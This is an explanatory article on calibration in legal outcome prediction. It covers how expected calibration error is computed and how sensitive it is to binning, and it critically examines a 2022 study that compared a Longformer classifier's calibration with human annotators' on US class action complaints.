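# Are language models better calibrated than lawyers at predicting legal outcomes?

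## Legal prediction, confidence and how calibration is measured

Legal outcome prediction means estimating how a dispute will end. Lawyers do it whenever a client asks whether to sue or settle, and scholars have tried to do it by computation since the 1940s and 1950s. A forecaster's confidence is calibrated if outcomes given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that come true.

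In 2022, Semo and colleagues plotted the calibration of a language model and human legal annotators on the same US class actions, and the model was far better calibrated. Many people would expect this result. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) describes accurate confidence as "a capacity humans notoriously lack", though the study he cites is about people's general tendency to overrate their own abilities and includes no forecasts by lawyers. How far the 2022 result applies to experienced lawyers and other language models depends partly on what calibration is and how researchers measure it.

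### What lawyers and models predict

The simplest question is who wins. In a trial court, that means whether the plaintiff, the party who sues, obtains anything from the defendant. On appeal, it means whether the higher court reverses the decision below. Stiglitz, for example, trained a model to forecast how each justice of the US Supreme Court will vote and, from those votes, whether the Court will reverse. Computer scientists call the general task legal judgment prediction. A survey, *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (2023), defines it as predicting the outcome of a judicial decision from the relevant facts and laws. In criminal cases, the outcome may be the charge or the length of the sentence.

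Outcomes in ordinary civil suits are harder to classify, because many suits end in a settlement that neither side would call a win or a loss. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) therefore treats settlement as a third outcome. It also uses only documents that the parties filed before the outcome, a precaution that much of the earlier research neglected. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports on a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict.

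A client needs a probability as well as a prediction of who will win, because most decisions in a lawsuit are about price. Suppose a plaintiff claims $1 million, each side would spend $100,000 on a trial, and the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 55%. On average, a trial is worth $450,000 to the plaintiff and costs the defendant $650,000, so any settlement between those sums leaves both better off. If the plaintiff's lawyer instead puts the chance at 90%, the plaintiff will refuse anything below $800,000, the defendant will still pay no more than $650,000, and they will go to trial. The lawyer would say the plaintiff will probably win at either 55% or 90%, but the higher estimate prevents a settlement.

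A prediction of who will win, given without a probability, is probably least useful in the cases that reach court. George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed in 1984 that parties tend to settle disputes with lopsided odds, which leaves the near-even ones for trial. Stiglitz tested this on Supreme Court cases using his model's probabilities and found that it largely held, with most predicted chances of reversal a little above one half. He also connects prediction to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 description of the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On that view, the law gives little guidance to people who cannot tell safe conduct from risky conduct.

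### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence here means the probability a forecaster attaches to a prediction, or a rating that stands in for one. Accuracy is the share of predictions that prove right. Calibration is how closely accuracy matches confidence at each level of confidence. In the standard illustration, from *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), about 80% of the statements to which a person assigns a probability of 80% should turn out true. The person is overconfident if only 70% do and underconfident if 95% do.

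No single case can show that a lawyer is badly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated lawyer should lose three in ten of the cases she gives a 70% chance of winning. Calibration has to be measured over many forecasts, and since few lawyers leave a long record of numerical forecasts, researchers usually pool forecasts from many people. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that pooling can hide individual miscalibration. Suppose one lawyer wins 75% of the cases she rates at 60%, while another wins 45% of the cases he rates at 60%. If researchers pool equal numbers of these forecasts, exactly 60% come true, so the pair look perfectly calibrated even though she is underconfident and he is overconfident.

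People easily confuse calibration with accuracy. The difference is easiest to see using the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the whole set of cases. If a court reverses in 70 appeals out of 100, a forecaster who knows nothing else can predict reversal every time at 70% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Pavlovic (2025) makes the same point in *Understanding Model Calibration* with animal pictures, seven in ten of which are cats. The court forecaster's predictions don't help a client who wants to know whether a particular appeal is strong.

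A classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) reports a test on simulated data in which a classifier was right 99% of the time, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 14 percentage points on average.

A 1962 experiment by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, shows that people's accuracy and confidence can change independently. Oskamp gave 28 psychology undergraduates 200 profiles from a personality test, half from psychiatric patients and half from medical ones, and asked them to say which was which and how likely they were to be right. They were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. He then split them into two groups for a second round, and both groups became better calibrated. One group learned some simple rules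 for reading the profiles, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%. The other group got feedback on its calibration and advice on how to improve it, and its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy stayed at 68%.

Base rates also matter for reading accuracy figures. The forecasts in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* were right for about three documents in five, compared with 45% for always naming the most common of the three outcomes. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much better the most confident forecasts were. When the model was most confident of a win or a loss, it was right for 95 to 97% of documents, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty, so few litigants would have something close to certainty about their case.

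### Trained classifiers and chat models

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. It learns these probabilities by training on very large amounts of writing. There are two quite different ways to get a legal forecast from it.

In the first, researchers take a fairly small language model, give it one output for each possible legal outcome, and train it further on past cases whose results they know. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) did this for the European Court of Human Rights in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*. They took LegalBERT, a small model already trained on legal text, and trained it on about 9,000 cases from 2001 to 2016. It learned to identify which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court found violated, given the facts of a case and the articles the applicant invoked. They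 tested it on about 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019. A model like this, called a classifier, can answer only the question it was built for, but it attaches a probability to every answer, so researchers can read its confidence directly without asking for it. Stiglitz's Supreme Court model, trained on about 9,000 individual votes, and the model in the 2022 class-action study are also of this kind.

The second way is to ask a general chat model. The user describes the case and asks who will win, with a confidence between 0 and 100. The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the rest of its reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish this stated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns internally to the words of its answer, and from behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer, which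 users also take as a sign of doubt. A model can be well calibrated on its internal probabilities, which most users don't see, and poorly calibrated on its stated confidence, or the other way round.

Good calibration in a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that a chat model is well calibrated, and chat model developers publish little about calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures for any of them.

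Language models in one study also relied on a few numbers when stating their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most frequent numbers made up 78 to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for more than two thirds of the questions, and was right on 79% of those. A person who answers "95" out of habit produces the same kind of data, which complicates the calculations that follow.

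### The calibration plot and the expected calibration error

To draw a calibration plot, researchers collect a large number of predictions whose outcomes are known and group those with similar confidence into bins. They plot each bin as a point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its predictions that proved right on the vertical axis. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

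The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the plot into one number. It is the average distance between confidence and results, in which large bins count for more than small ones:

ECE = Σ (bin size ÷ total) × |share right − mean confidence|

The Σ adds up the expression for every bin, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign from the difference. An invented set of 100 legal predictions shows how the formula works.

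| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Share of all predictions | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 63 | 63% | | 1.0 | **10** |

The forecaster's accuracy is 63% and its ECE is 10 percentage points. All three points lie below the diagonal, so the forecaster is overconfident at every level, and the ECE therefore equals its average confidence (73%) minus its accuracy. It is most overconfident at 95% confidence, where a quarter of its predictions were wrong.

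The ECE has no sign, so an ECE of 10 could mean that someone is too confident or too cautious. The plot shows which, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that it doesn't show how many predictions each point represents. In the example, the worst-looking point is based on 20 predictions, half as many as either of the others.

A forecaster can also achieve a low ECE without telling strong cases from weak ones. If the forecaster had assigned 63% to all 100 predictions, the ECE would have been zero, but clients could not have used the ratings to compare cases. The original ratings were too high, but they did allow this comparison, since cases rated at 95% succeeded more often than cases rated at 60%. Many researchers therefore report a second measure alongside the ECE, often the Brier score, which also penalises a forecaster for failing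 to separate strong cases from weak ones.

Calibration curves come from weather forecasting and psychology. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 weather predictions to show how confident he was. The predictions he marked 5 (almost certain) came true 98.5% of the time, and those he marked 3 (doubtful) came true 78.7% of the time. Psychologists began studying calibration in the laboratory in the 1950s. In 1961 Adams and Adams scored people by a "mean absolute discrepancy". As Lichtenstein and colleagues present the formula, it is the same weighted average of gaps between confidence and accuracy that is now called ECE.

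The 1976 review found overconfidence in most tasks, but rain forecasts were a conspicuous exception. The United States Weather Bureau's forecasts for the period immediately ahead, made in 1967 and 1968, had an average error of only 3 points. These professional forecasters gave probabilities every day and soon learned whether it had rained. The review suggested that this experience might explain the result, but called for more research on training before relying on that explanation. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) later extended the survey to 1980.

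Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced the name "expected calibration error" to machine learning in a 2015 paper, where they computed it with ten bins. Two years later, Guo and colleagues used the measure and found that neural networks, the kind of program to which language models belong, had become much more accurate over the preceding decades but worse calibrated. A small image classifier from 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a far deeper modern one was right more often but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

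### Two choices that change the number

An ECE depends on choices that readers of a headline figure seldom see, such as where to put the bin edges.

If 28 of the 40 predictions at 60% in the example had come true, the forecaster would be underconfident there by 10 points, and the ECE would be 12 points with a separate bin for each level of confidence. With bins 25 points wide, the predictions at 60% and 75% fall together (a prediction of exactly 75% goes into the lower bin). This bin holds 80 predictions with a mean confidence of 67.5%, and 54 of them came true, which is also 67.5%. The underconfidence at 60% cancels the overconfidence at 75%, so the bin contributes nothing and the ECE drops to 4 points, even though the forecasts are the same. Splitting existing bins never lowers the ECE and often raises it, because errors that cancelled within one bin may then be counted separately. When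 Dai and Wang went from 10 bins to 20 on one knowledge test, GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 8.2 points to 10.2.

Besides the number of bins there is the question of how to space them. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal slices, so a forecaster who mostly says 90 or 95 will fill one or two slices and leave the rest nearly empty. Equal-count bins put the same number of predictions into each bin, wherever on the scale they happen to fall. On the same knowledge test, with ten bins in both cases, Dai and Wang obtained these figures from identical answers:

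| Model | ECE, equal-width bins | ECE, equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.5 points | 7.8 points |

GPT-5.2 is better calibrated than Llama 4 Maverick whether ECE is computed with equal-width or equal-count bins. But if one paper had reported GPT-5.2's ECE with equal-width bins and another had reported Llama 4 Maverick's with equal-count bins, Llama 4 Maverick would have appeared better calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-count bins generally give a less biased estimate, and that the best number of bins depends on the number of predictions. With few predictions, chance alone can produce a sizeable ECE. Any comparison of a lawyer's ECE with a model's should at least use the same bins for both.

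The second choice is which probability to score. One option is the forecaster's confidence in the chosen answer. In a two-way question this runs from 50 to 100%, because a forecaster who thought an answer less than 50% likely would have chosen the other one. The other option is the probability of one fixed outcome, such as a win for the plaintiff, which runs from 0 to 100%. Psychologists call these the half-range and full-range methods. The two papers that established the ECE in machine learning made different choices. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues scored the probability of a fixed outcome, whereas Guo and colleagues scored confidence in the model's chosen answer. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) treats these as separate kinds of calibration, although both measures are called ECE.

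The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster predicts a win for the plaintiff in 20 cases and a win for the defendant in another 20, always with 75% confidence. Plaintiffs win 18 of the first 20 and 8 of the second, so the forecaster is right in 18 cases of the first group and 12 of the second, or 75% of all 40. The ECE is therefore zero when scored on the chosen answer.

The same forecasts can also be scored as probabilities that the plaintiff wins. In the first group, the forecaster gave plaintiffs a 75% chance and they won 90% of the time. In the second group, the forecaster gave them a 25% chance and they won 40% of the time. The ECE is 15 points because the forecaster underrated plaintiffs' chances by that much in both groups. A client who is a plaintiff would want to know this, but the half-range score doesn't show it.

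When settlement is a third outcome, the lower limit of confidence also changes, because the most likely of three outcomes may have a probability just above one third. ECEs from three-way and two-way forecasts therefore cover different ranges of confidence.

### Two senses in which a model may match a lawyer

A claim that a model's confidence matches a lawyer's could mean that the two are equally well calibrated, so that 80% from one is as trustworthy as 80% from the other, or that they are unsure about the same cases. A model can match a lawyer in one of these ways but not the other.

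A lawyer and a model can both be perfectly calibrated yet disagree about which cases are hard. Suppose they forecast the same 100 cases. The lawyer gives 90% confidence in the first fifty and 60% in the rest, the model does the opposite, and each is right exactly as often as its stated confidence implies. Their calibration plots would be identical, because a plot doesn't show which cases received which confidence level. If the model instead gave the same confidence as the lawyer in every case but picked the wrong side more often, they would be unsure about the same cases, but at most one of them would be calibrated.

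Xu and colleagues used the division of judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights as a measure of human doubt, and compared it with a model's probabilities for each alleged violation. If six of seven judges find a violation, the vote is split 86% to 14%, and a model that puts the chance of a violation at 70% differs by 16 percentage points.

They then applied temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This cut the ECE from 23.75 points to 2.99, but raised the average distance from the judges' votes over the same cases from 26.2 points to 36.6. Both changes happened because the correction pulled the model's probabilities toward the middle. This suited the model's actual error rate, but mostly moved the probabilities away from the judges' votes, which had been unanimous on 1,463 of the 1,575 alleged violations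 in the test.

On the 112 split votes, the distance fell from 41.0 points to 28.3. Xu and colleagues attribute this mostly to the correction having flattened all the probabilities, since a flat forecast will be closer to a divided court whatever the case is about. Their other evidence supports this reading. The uncorrected model did worse on split cases than on unanimous ones, so its performance partly tracked which cases were difficult. Among the split cases, though, how difficult a case was for the model had almost no correlation with how deeply the judges had disagreed.

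Judges' votes are an imperfect measure of how uncertain a lawyer was about the outcome. A lawyer who knew the judges might have predicted a four-to-three split, while a unanimous ruling may have surprised everyone who tried to forecast it. Finding out whether a model and a lawyer are uncertain about the same cases would require asking the lawyer how confident they are in each prediction before the court rules.

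## The study that compared lawyers and a model on the same cases

*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) mainly presents a new dataset of US lawsuits for training and testing prediction models. The comparison with human annotators is a short section near the end, and it leaves out several details that matter for interpreting the results.

The collection contains about 10,800 class action complaints dated 2012 to 2022. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone who suffered the same wrong, typically at least 40 people. In the complaint, which opens the lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers set out what the defendant allegedly did, which laws this broke and what the plaintiff wants. The paper reproduces pages from a 2020 complaint against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The plaintiff alleged that Clearview had collected about 3 billion photographs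 and extracted biometric data from every face. He asked for $1,000 per class member for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

Semo and colleagues used complaints, which give only the plaintiff's side, because they are closer to the information available when a lawsuit begins. Most earlier datasets used summaries of the facts written by judges or their clerks. Those summaries make prediction easier because courts write them to support the final decision.

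The researchers wrote rules to extract only two parts of each complaint: the factual background, which often cites evidence and dates, and the allegations, which usually name the law the defendant is accused of breaking. They left out the introduction, which contains details about the judge and the plaintiff, and the background on the parties. They were concerned that a model might learn from details of the company, such as its number of employees, instead of the substance of the case.

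### Do the labels show who won?

Semo and colleagues reduced every outcome to a win or a loss for the plaintiff:

| How the case ended | Label | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Win | 5,234 | 48.6% |
| Other outcome for the plaintiff | Win | 58 | 0.5% |
| Uncontested dismissal | Loss | 4,544 | 42.2% |
| Dismissal at the defendant's request | Loss | 755 | 7.0% |
| Other outcome for the defendant | Loss | 170 | 1.6% |

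In a settlement, the parties agree to end the dispute before a trial is over, usually in exchange for a payment from the defendant. In a dismissal, the court closes the case without a trial. Sometimes the judge does this by granting the defendant's formal motion, but far more often in this collection, the dismissal was uncontested, meaning that neither party opposed it.

Settlements and uncontested dismissals make up 91% of the cases, so the labels mostly separate suits that settled from suits that ended without opposition. In most of these cases no court decided who was right, although Semo and colleagues describe the task as estimating "how the court is going to decide".

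One can reasonably count a settlement as a win, since the plaintiff normally gets something. But the label doesn't distinguish a payment of many millions from one that barely covers the lawyers' fees. If a case like the one against Clearview settled for a few dollars per person, it would count as a win, even though the complaint asked for at least $1,000 each.

Uncontested dismissals are harder to interpret. Some plaintiffs drop a suit because they discover it is weak, but others may drop it because the defendant has paid them privately. In that case, the court's record may show only an unopposed dismissal. Semo and colleagues don't explain how they would have labelled such a case. If there are many of them, some of the cases counted as losses in the data are settlements.

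Doubtful labels probably lowered the annotators' scores more than the model's. The model learned from thousands of examples that a settlement counts as a win. The annotators had to predict whether the plaintiff would win or lose, and the paper's description of their task doesn't mention any instruction about settlements. An annotator who expected a small settlement might reasonably have answered "lose" and been marked wrong.

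### The annotators

The forecasters were final-year US law students and employees of Darrow, the company that ran the study. Semo and colleagues call the employees legal experts. Darrow has a commercial interest in legal prediction. Its *Valuation Clarity for High-Stakes Litigation* advertises outcome probabilities as part of the company's case evaluations.

Semo and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how many were students or whether any had worked on class actions. In the acknowledgements, they thank two Darrow employees for the annotation, so the group may have been very small. They nevertheless refer to "expert human lawyers" in their conclusions.

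The published annotations don't fill these gaps. Darrow (2022) describes the data as having one prediction and one confidence rating for each complaint, with no field identifying the annotator. Other researchers therefore can't use the data to compare employees with students, or check whether two people reading the same complaint would agree.

The annotators worked on 200 complaints that Semo and colleagues chose at random. They read the facts and allegations in each, predicted whether the plaintiff would win or lose, and rated their confidence from 1 (very unsure) to 5 (very sure). They were not allowed to look for news about the case or consult other legal websites. This kept them from finding the outcome but also took away much of what a lawyer would normally use. A lawyer advising a client would usually know the court and the defendant, and could ask the client about the evidence.

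### The model

The model was a Longformer, a 2020 language model designed for long documents. Semo and colleagues trained a publicly available version as a classifier with two outputs, win and lose. They used 6,877 complaints for training and 1,851 for validation, which means checking the model's performance during development. With the 200 annotated complaints, that makes 8,928, and they don't explain what happened to the remaining 1,800 or so.

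The Longformer received only the first 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of each complaint, while the annotators had access to the complete text. The average text was almost 2,700 tokens long, and one in ten was longer than 5,400. Because the facts came before the allegations, the cut often removed some or all of the allegations. This probably lowered the model's accuracy. In separate tests, models that received only allegations were right 65 to 67% of the time, while the two models that received the facts first were right about 63% of the time.

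The model's advantage was its training on thousands of outcomes. Semo and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions of a similar model, LegalBERT. In a complaint about unpaid overtime, the most influential word was "flsa", short for the Fair Labor Standards Act. They also found that some areas of law were strongly associated with one outcome.

A model could use that association without assessing whether a particular claim is strong. If 60% of wage claims in the training data settled, it could give every new wage claim a 60% chance and be well calibrated on them. The annotators did not receive settlement rates, so to do the same they would have needed to know from experience how often each kind of class action settles.

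### Accuracy

The main results were as follows:

| | Annotators | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 200 complaints | 53.5% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the 45 complaints that annotators rated 4 or 5 | 60% | 67% |
| ECE | 17.5 points | 5.14 points |
| ECE after temperature scaling | not adjusted | 2.34 points |

The annotators were right about 107 of the 200 complaints. They would have been right about 108 if they had predicted a win every time. Their accuracy of 53.5% is close to what guessing would produce, although Semo and colleagues say they did better than chance. The model was right about roughly 126 complaints, or 63%. Its accuracy was also about 63% in tests across the wider collection, so the 200 complaints don't seem to have been unusually easy or hard for it.

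Human experts have done much better on other legal prediction tasks. Semo and colleagues cite research on the Indian Supreme Court in which five legal experts agreed with the judges in 94% of cases, compared with 78% for the best model. But those experts could read the court's account of the facts and its reasoning. In a Brazilian study that also used text written by the court, every model beat 22 experts. Neither study shows how well experienced lawyers would do with only a complaint.

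The annotators were somewhat more accurate when they were more confident. They correctly predicted 27 of the 45 complaints that they rated 4 or 5 for confidence (60%) and 80 of the other 155 (52%). The model also did better on those 45, with an accuracy of 67% compared with about 62% on the rest. Semo and colleagues take this as a sign that the cases people felt sure about were easier to predict. The model got three more of the 45 complaints right than the annotators did.

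When the annotators were confidently wrong, they had usually predicted a win. The figures in the paper's appendix imply that they made 45 confident predictions: 33 wins, of which 18 came true, and 12 losses, of which 9 came true. The annotators may have given too much weight to documents that lawyers had written to be persuasive. They may also have recognised some strong claims that the plaintiffs later dropped in return for a private payment, which would be labelled as losses. A breakdown of the mistakes by how each case ended would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

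### The calibration result

The calibration plot shows the annotators' five ratings alongside the model's probabilities, which Semo and colleagues sorted into five bins. They calculated that the annotators' ECE was more than three times the model's. The 17.5 points depend on what probability the researchers assigned to each rating, which they don't report.

They also don't specify which cases they used to calculate the model's ECE. The accuracy figures for people and model come from the same 200 complaints, but the caption of the calibration plot refers only to the "Full Text dataset", their name for the whole collection when it includes both facts and allegations. The model's ECE could therefore come from the 200 annotated complaints, the 1,851 validation complaints or some larger set. If it came from thousands of cases and the annotators' came from 200, part of the gap would be due to sample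 size, because chance inflates ECE more in small samples.

According to the abstract, the model was "significantly better calibrated than the human experts". In research papers, "significantly" usually means that a statistical test found the difference unlikely to be due to chance, but Semo and colleagues report no such test of calibration. They also give no margin of error for the ECE of either the annotators or the Longformer. The word is therefore best read here as meaning that the gap was large.

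### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling reduced the Longformer's ECE from 5.14 to 2.34 points. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this simple method worked surprisingly well on most of the datasets they tried.

A classifier with two outputs first produces a raw score for each outcome, called a logit, and then converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature scaling divides both scores by the same number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

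P(win) = e^(a ÷ T) ÷ [e^(a ÷ T) + e^(b ÷ T)]

Here a is the score for a win, b is the score for a loss, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the model gives a win a score of 2 and a loss a score of 0. With T = 1, which leaves the scores as they are, the probability of a win is 88%. With T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 73%. With T = 0.5, they become 4 and 0, and it rises to 98%. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

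To choose T, researchers find the value that gives the highest overall probability to the known outcomes of a set of cases. The model shouldn't have trained on these cases, according to the documentation for TorchUncertainty's *TemperatureScaler*, a software tool for fitting T. They should also be different from the cases used to measure the final ECE, because otherwise T is tested on the same outcomes it was fitted to. Semo and colleagues don't say which cases they used to fit the Longformer's temperature, so the 2.34 points may make the model look somewhat better calibrated than it is.

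The adjustment never changes which outcome the model gives the higher probability, so the Longformer's accuracy stayed at 63%. In a two-way forecast, it also leaves the ranking of cases by predicted probability unchanged, so the model gets no better at distinguishing strong cases from weak ones. Semo and colleagues made no comparable adjustment to the annotators' ratings.

### Four other models were worse calibrated than the annotators

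The paper doesn't give the Longformer's fitted temperature, but its appendix lists temperatures for four other models, which received only the allegations:

| Model | Reported temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.19 | 23.4 points | 5.1 points |
| CaseLawBERT | 0.20 | 25.7 points | 2.6 points |
| LegalBERT | 0.22 | 24.8 points | 3.1 points |
| LegalRoBERTa | 0.13 | 28.0 points | 1.9 points |

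With the formula above, temperatures this low would make every prediction much more extreme, implying that the models had been badly underconfident. That would be surprising, because the documentation for Ludwig's *Probability Calibration*, another software tool, describes temperatures below 1 as rarely needed.

The likely explanation is a difference in convention. Some researchers multiply the scores by a number instead of dividing them, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls this number the inverse temperature. Multiplying by 0.13 is the same as dividing by about 7.7, which makes predictions much less extreme. The documentation for netcal, the software library Semo and colleagues used, describes temperature scaling as dividing the scores by T, but it describes logistic calibration, a related method that can also run as temperature scaling, as multiplying them by a weight.

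The ECEs before adjustment were between 23 and 28 points, which fits overconfidence much better than underconfidence. The models were correct about 65 or 66% of the time and their confidence couldn't fall below 50%, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 16 points. If LegalRoBERTa gave an outcome a 99% chance, multiplying its scores by 0.13 would reduce that to 65%, almost exactly the model's accuracy.

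The four models were therefore almost certainly overconfident, and their ECEs were all higher than the annotators' 17.5 points. If Semo and colleagues had compared the annotators with any of these models before temperature scaling, the annotators would have appeared better calibrated. This comparison is rough, because Semo and colleagues gave the models different text than they gave the annotators and tested them on different cases. Of the five models with a reported ECE, only the Longformer was well calibrated before temperature scaling, and the paper doesn't explain why.

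### What the broader claim requires

To conclude from this study that language models are better calibrated than lawyers at predicting legal outcomes, one has to accept five premises:

1. The ratings are probabilities. An annotator who chose 4 had a particular chance of being right in mind, and the calculation of the ECE used roughly that chance.
2. The sample is large enough. Another 200 complaints, or another few annotators, would have produced a similar gap.
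3. The gap is more than a gap in accuracy or in after-the-fact adjustment. Semo and colleagues themselves suggest that the annotators' lower accuracy might explain their worse calibration.
4. The annotators stand for expert lawyers. Semo and colleagues point out that lawyers often specialise in narrow areas, whereas these complaints covered many, so even qualified annotators may have been working outside their field.
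5. This model stands for language models. The Longformer had trained on thousands of class actions with known outcomes, which a chat model may never have done.

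## Turning a one-to-five rating into a probability

To calculate an ECE, researchers need each forecaster's confidence as a percentage. The annotators in the class-action study only rated their confidence from 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure"), so Semo and colleagues must have assigned a probability to each rating to calculate an ECE of 17.5 points. Other assignments would have given very different ECEs for the same answers.

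### What a rating leaves open

If an annotator rates one complaint 4 and another 2, we know she is surer about the first, but not how much surer, or whether her 4 means 70% or 95%. Psychologists often explain ratings with signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. In this theory, a person's sense of the evidence varies continuously, and the person uses thresholds to divide it into ratings. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* explains that a scale with five levels needs four thresholds for each possible answer.

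Each person chooses where to put these thresholds. Two annotators who feel the same about a complaint may rate it 3 and 4 because one demands more evidence before giving a 4. The published data don't identify the annotators, so nobody can correct for such differences.

People may also be rating how sure they are of a probability estimate, rather than how sure they are of the outcome. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey that asked for both a probability and a confidence rating for short medical case descriptions. In one case, the average probability was between 41% and 49%, depending on the answer scale, but the average confidence was between 72 and 76 out of 100. Many respondents seem to have been fairly sure that the chances were roughly even. A lawyer could feel the same way about a lawsuit. Semo and colleagues asked the annotators how confident they were of being correct,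 which makes it less likely that they gave ratings of this kind but doesn't rule it out.

### What "very unsure" means when there are two answers

Someone with no idea whether a plaintiff will win or lose will guess right about half the time, so a rating of 1 ("very unsure") most naturally means a probability of about 50%. But a researcher who matches the five ratings to five equal bins between 0 and 100% will treat it as a probability of 20% or less.

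An experiment on memory supports the first reading. Tekin and Roediger (2017), in *The range of confidence scales does not affect the relationship between confidence*, asked 96 undergraduates to study lists of 100 words. The students then saw 200 words, half of them new, and had to say whether each was old or new. The test was hard because the new words were closely associated with the old ones, such as "chair" for "table". After each answer, the students rated their confidence from "not confident at all" to "totally confident", and a quarter of them did so on a scale from 1 to 5. These were the results when they said that a word was old:

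| Rating | Share right |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 88% |

Answers with the lowest ratings were correct a little less than half the time, far above the 20% that a rating of 1 would represent with equal bins. "Totally confident" answers were wrong about one time in eight.

Semo and colleagues may have used the whole range from 0 to 100% for their models. They report that their other models were poorly calibrated at confidence below 20%. In a two-way choice, a model's confidence in its preferred answer can't be below 50%, so they were probably using the probability of one fixed outcome, such as a win. If they treated the Longformer the same way and matched the annotators' ratings to its five bins, the plot would compare different quantities. A rating of 1, which expresses doubt, would appear beside the bin in which the model was at least 80% sure that the plaintiff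 would lose.

### The rule behind the 17.5 points

Semo and colleagues don't explain in their paper how they converted the ratings. The description of the published annotations, *USClassActions* (2022), doesn't explain it either. It lists the annotator's confidence as a text field and gives no probabilities. They calibrated their models with the software library netcal. According to its documentation, the library's ECE function takes confidence as numbers and sorts it into bins, ten by default, so a user with ratings has to convert them first. Semo and colleagues don't say whether they used this function for the annotators.

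The rule behind the 17.5 points is therefore unknown, although the code released with the paper may contain it. The paper doesn't report how many complaints received each rating, but the annotation file has a rating for every complaint, so other researchers could count the ratings and check which rules give 17.5 points.

Software that automatically converts scores can easily change what a rating means. *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*, from LM-Polygraph, a toolkit for measuring the uncertainty of language models, includes an option that turns the lowest score in a set into 0 and the highest into 1, and spaces the others between them. Applied to the annotators' ratings, this would turn "very unsure" into 0%, as if the annotator were certain of being wrong. There is no evidence that Semo and colleagues did this.

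### How much the choice matters

The published counts allow a rough calculation with two groups. The annotators were right about 80 of the 155 complaints that they rated 1, 2 or 3 (51.6%), and about 27 of the 45 that they rated 4 or 5 (60%). Suppose the lower ratings mean 50% on average and the higher ones 75%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 1.6 and 15 points, and the ECE is:

(155 ÷ 200) × 1.6 + (45 ÷ 200) × 15 ≈ 4.6 points

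That is slightly lower than the 5.14 points that Semo and colleagues reported for the Longformer before temperature scaling. If the two groups correspond to 60% and 90%, the annotators' ECE is about 13 points, and if they correspond to 40% and 90%, it is about 16. The annotators' figures are new calculations from the paper's counts, and each is a minimum, because giving all five ratings their own bins could raise the ECE but not lower it.

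The next table applies five simple rules to the same counts. The number of complaints at each rating is unknown, so the table shows two possibilities. In the first, the annotators used each rating within a group equally often, so the average rating is 2 in the lower group and 4.5 in the higher group. In the second, they used only 3 and 4.

| Rule | Probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 | ECE if used evenly (at least) | ECE if only 3 and 4 used |
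|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the rating by five | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100% | 15.8 points | 11.0 points |
| Midpoints of five equal bins from 0 to 100% | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 21.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Stretch the ratings from 0 to 100% | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 26.8 points | 4.6 points |
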